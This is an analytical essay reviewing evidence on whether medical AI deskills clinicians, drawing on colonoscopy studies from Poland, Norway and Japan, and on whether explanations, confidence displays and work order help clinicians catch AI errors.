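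Reviews sometimes confuse errors made while using AI with a loss of skill. In *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a review of the risk of deskilling, Heudel counts as evidence a 12% rise in false alarms among radiologists who saw wrong AI prompts, and frequent reversals of diagnosis among pathologists under time pressure. These results show how clinicians perform under misleading advice or pressure, but not that they had become worse at working alone.

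### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plant operators, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that automation weakens people's skills. Engineers automate a process partly because people make mistakes, but they still leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that operators become worse at taking over because manual skills decline without use and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day.

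The damage may also take a generation to appear. Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of early automated plants had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would not have this experience. Similarly, consultants who trained before AI might catch its errors well for twenty years, and their hospital's performance might then fall as they retire, even though neither the software nor the hospital's rules had changed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which least often need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training.

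Clinicians are in some ways worse placed than plant operators. An alarm often alerts an operator when she has to take over, but a clinician usually has to notice for herself that the software is wrong, which also takes skill.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team examined accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks it had been doing for them. This fits the argument that relying on AI weakens skills, but most clinical decision support leaves clinicians doing much of the work, so their skills may decline more slowly or not at all.

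### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for cancer and for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates go with better prevention of bowel cancer, so hospitals use the rate to judge quality. The rate also depends on the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas.

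Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. Because the centres were in a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

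The 19 endoscopists, the doctors who perform these examinations, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, or 22.4%. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

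The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer, so the adenomas they missed may have been mostly less dangerous. But advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial change in their detection.

The fall also varied widely between centres. In the table, each centre's later figures are its published total minus its earlier colonoscopies.

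| Centre | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived, on days without it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention that doctors there may have had more skill to lose, or that these centres may just have had an unusually good three months and then returned to normal. A return to normal could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it can't easily explain why the average fell, unless the centres as a group had been unusually lucky beforehand.

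The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the women account for about two-thirds of that shortfall. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, and a result that depends so heavily on five people needs repeating.

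### Other explanations for the fall

The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists who had other reasons for a colonoscopy. The analysis included 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that more of the later patients were men and more had sedation, both of which would normally raise the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it.

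Adjusting for age and sex deals with only part of this problem. The researchers did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in 35% of cases before AI was introduced and 40% afterwards. How often doctors find polyps can vary greatly with the reason. In a Norwegian study discussed below, they found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 30% of those who came because of symptoms.

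Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 186 of 734 colonoscopies (25.3%), a lower rate than they had achieved alone before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the patients were similar, the doctors had kept their skills and the AI worked that well, the rate should have been about 36%. The lower rate suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas, that the AI helped much less than in the trials, or that the doctors' skills had declined and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

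Budzyń and colleagues favour the last explanation. If it is right, and doctors who use AI on some days do worse than before on days without it, trials that compare their results with and without AI will overstate its benefit. Researchers could test this by comparing doctors' unaided results during a trial with their results before it began.

The doctors may also have hurried. The records did not include how long they spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the camera, so the researchers could not check.

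Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability, because three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to have drifted for reasons unrelated to AI, but it also counts against rapid deskilling. They suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when making decisions without AI, which would be a change in effort more than a loss of ability. The distinction makes no difference to a patient examined without AI, but a hospital could probably correct a bad habit much faster than it could rebuild a lost skill.

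Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. They call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what a reliable tool does for them and attend more to other parts of the job. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching each frame for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. This could be good for patients as long as the AI is on. But the Polish study did not measure where doctors directed their attention, so it can't show that reallocation is already happening, which is their claim.

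Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside van de Sande's, cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they used AI. They take this to mean that the doctors wait for the AI to mark something instead of searching for themselves. If doctors kept that habit when working without AI, it would explain the Polish result even if they had lost no ability.

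The researchers became more cautious. They had told The Hospitalist that a fall of this size across several centres "points to a genuine change in behavior". Four months after the study appeared, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote in their reply to the letters that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better studies should determine whether the effect is real.

### Results from Norway and Japan

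Two other studies did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

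| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed clearly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but the three who had started with the lowest rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The gain almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy.

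This conflicts with the Polish result less than it seems to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which could account for much of the Polish fall.

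The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

The Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because only half of the examination rooms had AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years, half of them with AI. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before AI was introduced improved when working without it, while the others stayed about the same.

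*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on this study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, is less reassuring. Doctors found larger adenomas more often in the group without AI, and cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But doctors rarely miss that many cancers, so it seems at least as likely that the patients in the two groups differed despite the researchers' attempt to match them. Either way, the letter is about how well doctors work with AI, not whether they become less skilled at working without it.

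These studies make it plausible that some doctors who use AI on some days do worse on days without it, but they provide little evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Only one of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review, the Polish one, measured how well doctors performed without AI after a period of using it.

### Learning with an AI assistant

To detect never-skilling, researchers need to compare trainees who use AI with a group that learns without it, because trainees who never had the skill can't be compared with their earlier selves. Lenharo describes a randomised trial of this kind, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran with software engineers. All 52 participants did a basic coding task with access to instructions and the web, and the researchers prompted half of them to use an AI assistant as well. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the engineers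 who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%.

The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's work. If doctors learn in the same way, training with AI could most weaken their ability to check its recommendations, which their hospitals expect them to do.

Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in how people see their effects. That interest is less likely to explain this result, which is unfavourable to such tools. But the study had not been peer reviewed when Lenharo described it, and the trial was short. A quiz taken straight after one task can show that people learned less from that task, but not that they would still be behind after a year of similar work. The participants were also working engineers who already knew how to program, so the trial can't show what happens to beginners.

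ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that participants who fully delegated the work to AI finished faster but learned less. People who ask AI to explain things may learn more than people who have it finish the task, although the participants who chose to delegate may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

We know much more about how trainees perform with AI than about what they can do without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that these doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It names AI's effect on their unaided work after training as the priority for future research. A supervisor who sees only aided results could easily miss weak unaided skills. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes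 an editorial warning that AI might become a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is removed.

### Surveys of clinicians' worries

In a 2026 survey of American health workers reported by Lenharo, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried that over-reliance on AI would make them lose skills. According to ThePrint, the share of doctors using AI every day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, and the share of nurses rose from 16% to 32%.

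The survey recorded clinicians' worries, which can't show that reliance on AI is already eroding their abilities, although ThePrint presents the survey as a sign of this. Some respondents may have noticed a real decline, while others may have read about the Polish study. A clinician's confidence in her skills would be equally weak evidence that she had kept them, since people are poor judges of how they use automation. The American College of Physicians treats deskilling as an ethical risk for which physicians are responsible, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). Its position isn't evidence of how common deskilling is.

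### Skills that clinicians could give up, and skills that AI could teach

Losing a skill is not always bad, according to Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco. In the Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, he says that he can no longer read a map and that this is fine. But he found the Polish study sobering, and he thinks physicians need to stay sharp because AI tools will not always be available.

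Maps are also an easy case because a driver whose phone sends her to the wrong town finds out when she arrives. If a doctor and the software both miss an adenoma, the patient may not find out for years, and by then nobody may connect the cancer with that examination. Giving up a skill is therefore much safer when errors quickly become obvious, or when there is another way to check the machine. For example, a nurse who can't do long division can still use a calculator safely if she knows roughly how large a dose should be, because she will notice an answer that is ten times too high.

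AI might also improve clinicians' skills. When it marks a flat, pale polyp that a trainee has missed, she learns what such polyps look like. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so one or two unusually talented trainees could have produced the difference. The improvement among the better Japanese doctors also fits the idea that AI can improve skills, though they may have improved for other reasons.

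Whether a trainee learns from AI probably depends on whether she makes her own attempt first. If the AI marks a polyp before she has searched for it, she learns that it is there but gets no practice at finding one. Clinicians can also learn the AI's mistakes. In a study by Vinas and colleagues, physicians still believed meaningless AI labels after seeing 60 patients' outcomes, although the researchers did not test whether the physicians would make the same mistakes once the labels were gone.

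### The skills that catch AI errors

The skills a clinician needs to catch an AI error depend on the kind of error. Catching an omission error means finding what the software missed, which usually takes the same searching skill the software was supposed to support. Suppose AI marks nothing in 100 patients who have adenomas, and endoscopists would find adenomas in 70 of them unaided. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If that was a real loss of skill and it applied equally to these patients, the endoscopists would find adenomas in only about 55.

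To catch a commission error, the clinician has to judge something the software has already pointed out, such as whether a marked bump is a polyp or a harmless fold. She could become slow at finding polyps and still be good at judging the ones the software marks. To catch a language model's error, she needs to know enough about the subject to notice one false statement among many true ones. She could also look up each statement, but she would rarely have time.

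Hospitals could overlook mis-skilling because it may not lower a clinician's test scores. In a hypothetical example, software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and two doctors working alone are each wrong in 100. The first doctor's errors are unrelated to the software's, so she is right in about 45 of the 50 cases the software gets wrong. The second learned from the software and repeats 40 of its errors, so she is right in only 10 of those cases. Both doctors would score 90% in an examination, but the second would be far less useful as a check on the software.

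A loss of skill can also make it reasonable to check less. Using the earlier figures, a clinician whose checks catch 60% of errors should check if the software is wrong more than about 0.83% of the time. If her checks catch only 40%, and she overrides correct advice as often as before, that threshold rises to about 1.2%. Her checks would then do more harm than good with software that is wrong 1% of the time, but if she stopped checking, she would get even less practice.

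A clinician whose skills have weakened might not notice the decline. She would catch fewer of the software's errors, as she would if she checked fewer cases, so the software would seem to have become more accurate when she had become worse at checking it.

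## What the system shows: explanations, confidence and commands

A hospital can change what the software shows its clinicians, even though it can't quickly restore skills they have lost. One popular proposal is to display the reasons for each recommendation, so that clinicians can see when the reasons are bad. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible for this purpose.

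The proposal assumes that the explanation of a wrong recommendation reveals the error, that the clinician can recognise it, and that reading the explanation takes less work than solving the case alone. Suppose the software diagnoses a heart attack in the patient with the torn aorta and lists the findings it used. If the list includes blood pressures of 160 in one arm and 115 in the other, a doctor who knows that such a difference can be a sign of a tear may see the problem in seconds. If the list includes only the chest pain and the electrocardiogram, every item may be true without any of them pointing to a tear.

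Explanations also do little to prevent omission errors. A heat map can show which part of a scan led a model to flag a possible tumour, but a scan with no marks usually comes with no explanation for the clinician to check.

### Heat maps from a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians when a model relies on the wrong information. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

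Two cases came without AI. Another six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the areas that had most influenced the model.

| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
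|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan, the biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density, which is a clue to age. The explanations therefore revealed the error, but they did not clearly help. The difference of 2.3 points between the two groups had a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. Sarah Jabbour interprets this to mean that clinicians have to understand what a heat map shows before they can use it to find a fault.

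Most errors would be harder to see than these. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but the model can use the right area and still get the diagnosis wrong. Pneumonia and heart failure both affect the lungs, for example, so a model that confuses them may highlight exactly the area a doctor would expect.

Other studies of medical images have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, though the further gain could be due to chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cancers and on harmless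 lesions) by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. The dermatologists' eye movements suggested that they worked harder when they disagreed with the AI, so explanations may help without making disputed cases easier.

### Explanations in prose

A language model can justify its recommendation in sentences, as a colleague would. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied these explanations with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student answered 15 prescribing questions, each with five possible drugs, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each question, students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be correct, then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. A randomly chosen half of the students saw the advice with an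 explanation.

The researchers measured accuracy as the probability a student assigned to the correct drug. When the AI was right, as it was in 73% of cases, explanations raised average accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it by 4.9 points, from 14.3% to 9.4%.

The average effect was still positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

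If explanations continued to raise students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lower it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, they would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than 4.9/(6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%, of cases. Almost any software a hospital would buy could meet that threshold. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the average gain would be about 5.7 points, but students would still do 4.9 points worse whenever it was wrong. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that explanations had become more useful, even though they still made the AI's errors harder for clinicians to catch.

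At the AI's actual accuracy of 73%, the gain would disappear if a point of accuracy lost when the advice is wrong mattered about 3.5 times as much as a point gained when it is right. This could easily be true when the wrong advice recommends a dangerous drug and the right advice only replaces an adequate drug with a better one.

The students answered before they saw the advice, so Khanna and colleagues could also separate those who first chose the right drug from those who did not.

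| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

In the second row, the student already knew the right answer and the AI was wrong. A human check is most likely to work in these cases, but they are also where explanations did the most harm. For students who started with the right drug, explanations would raise average accuracy only if the AI was right in at least 96% of their cases. For students who started with the wrong drug, explanations helped a lot when the AI was right and could do little harm when it was wrong, because these students' answers were already wrong.

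Even without explanations, students who had started with the right drug put only 35.7% on it after seeing wrong advice, so the advice itself seems to have done more harm than adding an explanation did.

### Why the students could not tell good reasons from bad

Khanna and colleagues suggest that a language model's reasons are equally fluent whether its answer is right or wrong, and that readers take fluency as a sign that an answer is right. One of their examples shows how hard the reasons can be to judge. A 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack had slightly raised LDL cholesterol and very high triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate a 30% chance. Its explanation repeated his laboratory results, included the fact that fenofibrate works better on triglycerides, and ended with the recommendation that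 atorvastatin should come first.

To judge that conclusion, a student has to know when triglycerides are high enough to take priority over cholesterol. That is most of the original question, so the explanation saves her little work. *In Search of Verifiability* argues more generally that explanations help people only to the extent that they make an answer easier to verify. The two blood-pressure readings would do that for the doctor with the chest-pain patient, but a paragraph of plausible reasoning may not.

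The students were also more certain when the AI's wrong advice came with an explanation. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by summing the squares of the probabilities that a student gave to the five drugs. The sum is 1 if she gives all the probability to one drug and 0.2 if she divides it equally. With wrong advice, the average was 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one.

Their evidence for over-reliance is less clear in one respect. They calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. With explanations, the average was 88.2% when the AI was right, well above its true accuracy of 73%. But an explanation also contains medical information, and a student who finds good reasons in it should sometimes trust the answer more than the AI's overall accuracy would justify. The average when the AI was wrong, 79.2%, is more worrying because the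 added trust led students away from the right drug.

The participants were students answering examination questions, although the paper often calls them physicians. They answered 61.7% of similar questions correctly on their own. Experienced doctors might recognise more of the bad reasons.

### Skin images, doctors and the public

A study of skin images seems at first to show that doctors can do this. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 153 primary care physicians with 320 medical students and 623 members of the public. Nature Medicine published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here come from the preprint, but Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main results for the published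 version.

Each participant judged 12 images with one of four displays, assigned at random. One display showed only the AI's prediction and confidence. The other three showed the prediction with either a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. Members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of each person's 12 images.

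| Change in the public's accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. On these figures, the explanation would raise average accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Khanna's experiment showed the same pattern, with a lower break-even point.

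The physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease themselves, and the AI was right in about 9.5 of their 12 cases. Its help raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points on average, and wrong predictions did not noticeably reduce their accuracy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports this as clinicians catching the AI's errors.

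But this result does not show that the physicians resisted the AI's errors, though it is compatible with their having done so. Without AI, their first-choice diagnoses were right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few right answers that the AI's errors could change. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If they did as well on those images as on the others, all 153 physicians together would have had about 44 right answers on them without AI, or 11 for each display. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have followed bad advice without changing the accuracy score.

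The comparison with medical students deals with part of this problem, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they answered incorrectly every time the AI was wrong. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But a student who never looked at the AI's advice would also count as deferential if she got those two or three cases wrong on her own. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the two groups' knowledge of skin disease rather than how readily they followed the AI.

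Physicians improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a written explanation, but this difference could be due to chance. Physicians who saw explanations were, however, more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, even on cases where the AI had erred. This could help in a clinic even if a doctor's first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague. Physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its diagnosis and explanation before making their own, which is a reason to consider the order of work as well as the display.

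### Confidence and calibration

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations selectively, for example only when the AI is unusually confident. They estimate that explaining every recommendation would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, and explaining only those the AI is most confident about $2.42 billion. But their stated inputs of 500 million diagnoses a year, $11,000 per error and a gain of 3.3 percentage points multiply to about $180 billion, so the dollar figures deserve little weight. The proposal could still be sensible, but only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to when it is right.

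Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 70% of the recommendations shown with 70% confidence should be correct. Suppose a calibrated system gives these results in 1,000 cases.

| Displayed confidence | Cases | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 40 |
| 70% | 200 | 60 |

The system is right 90% of the time overall. If it displayed 90% for every case, it would still be calibrated, but the number wouldn't help a clinician choose which cases to check. A useful signal also has to separate doubtful cases from safer ones, as this one does by grouping 60 of the 100 errors in a fifth of the patients.

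If a clinician has time to check 200 cases and catches 60% of the errors in the cases she checks, she will catch about 12 errors by choosing cases at random and 36 by choosing those with low confidence. But if she used to check all 1,000 cases, she caught 60 errors, including 24 in the 800 cases she now skips. A good confidence signal can therefore make patients less safe if it leads a clinician who checked everything to check less, although it also saves her time and prevents some wrong overrides of correct advice.

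When a recommendation is wrong, showing 95% confidence leaves the patient worse off than showing no score, because it gives the doctor a reason not to check. Even a well-calibrated system is wrong for about one in 20 patients at that confidence, and a poorly calibrated one will be wrong more often, for example on images from a new scanner. The confidence needed to skip a check also depends on how serious a missed problem would be. In the earlier example, a quick check for a torn aorta was worthwhile even at a risk of about 1 in 2,400, so 95% confidence would be far too low to justify skipping it.

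### Evidence on confidence displays

The early evidence comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice, were better at judging the aid's accuracy, and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

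Pilots can feel an aircraft respond within seconds, which gives them another way to check the aid. Doctors seldom get such quick feedback, so a misleading confidence signal could go uncorrected for much longer.

Khanna and colleagues also tested a simple confidence display. Half of their students saw one recommended drug, and the others saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each.

| Average accuracy | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
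|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommended drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Students who saw probabilities did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. Without explanations, the two effects almost cancelled out, and average accuracy was 67.7% with probabilities and 68.1% without. The students may also have copied the numbers. If the display showed 70% for the wrong drug and 30% for the right one, a student who divided her own points the same way would score 30% without checking anything.

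Khanna and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation can remove much of the caution that a probability encourages. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points with probabilities and by 3.1 points without them. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the harm from explanations worse, but the difference between those losses could easily be due to chance. Students who saw both probabilities and explanations also still did better when the advice was wrong than students who saw one drug with an explanation.

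### A warning light for language models

A randomised trial in Pakistan gives the most direct evidence that confidence signals can help physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), describes how 72 physicians already trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

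Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numerical rating with a coloured light for each case. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record of the same title, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. Safety warnings stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

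Reviewers scored the answers in much the same way as in the earlier Pakistani trial. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points in the earlier trial, so an effect of this size would matter, but the interval also includes very small effects.

Qazi and colleagues gave both cues to the same group, so the trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the light. The light is more likely to have helped physicians decide which cases to check, because the reminder was the same for every case. But the reminder that the AI makes mistakes might have made them check everything more carefully, and it would be much easier to provide.

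The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in practice. Other language models may quite easily detect errors that were deliberately added to a recommendation, but they may be much worse at detecting mistakes they would have made themselves. If all three models learned the same outdated treatment from similar texts, they could agree on it with complete confidence and the light would be green.

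A physician who sees that green light has one less reason to be suspicious, and the warning beside it also appears beside every correct recommendation. The 7.6-point average doesn't show how physicians behave in that situation. To find out, researchers would have to collect errors that language models make on their own, include some that receive a green light, and compare physicians' answers on those cases with and without the light. Until someone does this, a hospital could reasonably have physicians check recommendations that get a red light, but it has much less evidence for letting them skip the check when the light is green.

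### Describing a condition or commanding an action

Designers can also change the kind of advice the software gives. A status display describes a condition, such as "blood pressure differs between the arms", while a command display gives an instruction, such as "start blood thinners". With a status display, the doctor still has to work out what to do, and may notice along the way that something doesn't fit.

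Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared status and command displays with 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had each type of display and nine had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no display. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for high-risk work, including medicine, unless the aid was perfectly reliable.

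That recommendation now looks weaker. McGuirl and Sarter did not reproduce the difference between the displays when they returned to the icing task in 2006, and nine pilots in a group was a small basis for a general rule. The Berlin experiment with 56 students also casts doubt on it. Manzey and colleagues found that automation bias did not depend on which of three versions of the aid the students had, although the versions ranged from one that only named the fault to one that also carried out the repair.

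The distinction between descriptions and commands may matter less when the description is itself a conclusion. In the Berlin simulation, a student who accepted the wrong diagnosis had little reason to question the repair that went with it. Similarly, a doctor who believes a description such as "heart attack" will usually start the treatment that a command would have recommended. A display of the two blood pressures leaves her more to interpret, but it also gives her the evidence she needs to reject the diagnosis.

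## Changing the order of work, training and testing

A doctor can ignore even a well-designed display, so hospitals may also have to change how she works. They can make her record her own diagnosis before the software shows its answer, expose her to the software's mistakes during training, or test her on the job to see whether she catches them. Researchers have tried only some of these measures on clinicians.

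| Measure | Problem it targets | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Accepting an answer without forming a view | Experiments with physicians, veterinary radiologists and laypeople |
| Meeting wrong advice in training | Too much trust before the first failure | Laboratory experiments outside medicine |
| Warnings, prompts or a second person | Neglecting to check | Experiments with students and airline pilots |
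| Accountability | Saving effort at someone else's expense | Experiments outside medicine |
| Planted errors | Long periods in which no error comes to light | Mainly a recommendation, borrowed from airport screening |
| Returning tasks to the person | Attention drifting to other work | Experiments in flight simulators |
| Regular work without AI | Loss of skill | Mainly a recommendation |
| Independent readings and audits | Errors that nobody notices | Mainly a recommendation |

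### Deciding before seeing the advice

If the doctor with the chest-pain patient has to enter a diagnosis and her main reason for it before she sees the software's diagnosis, she has to think about the case before she can accept "heart attack". The hospital also gets a record of her unaided answer.

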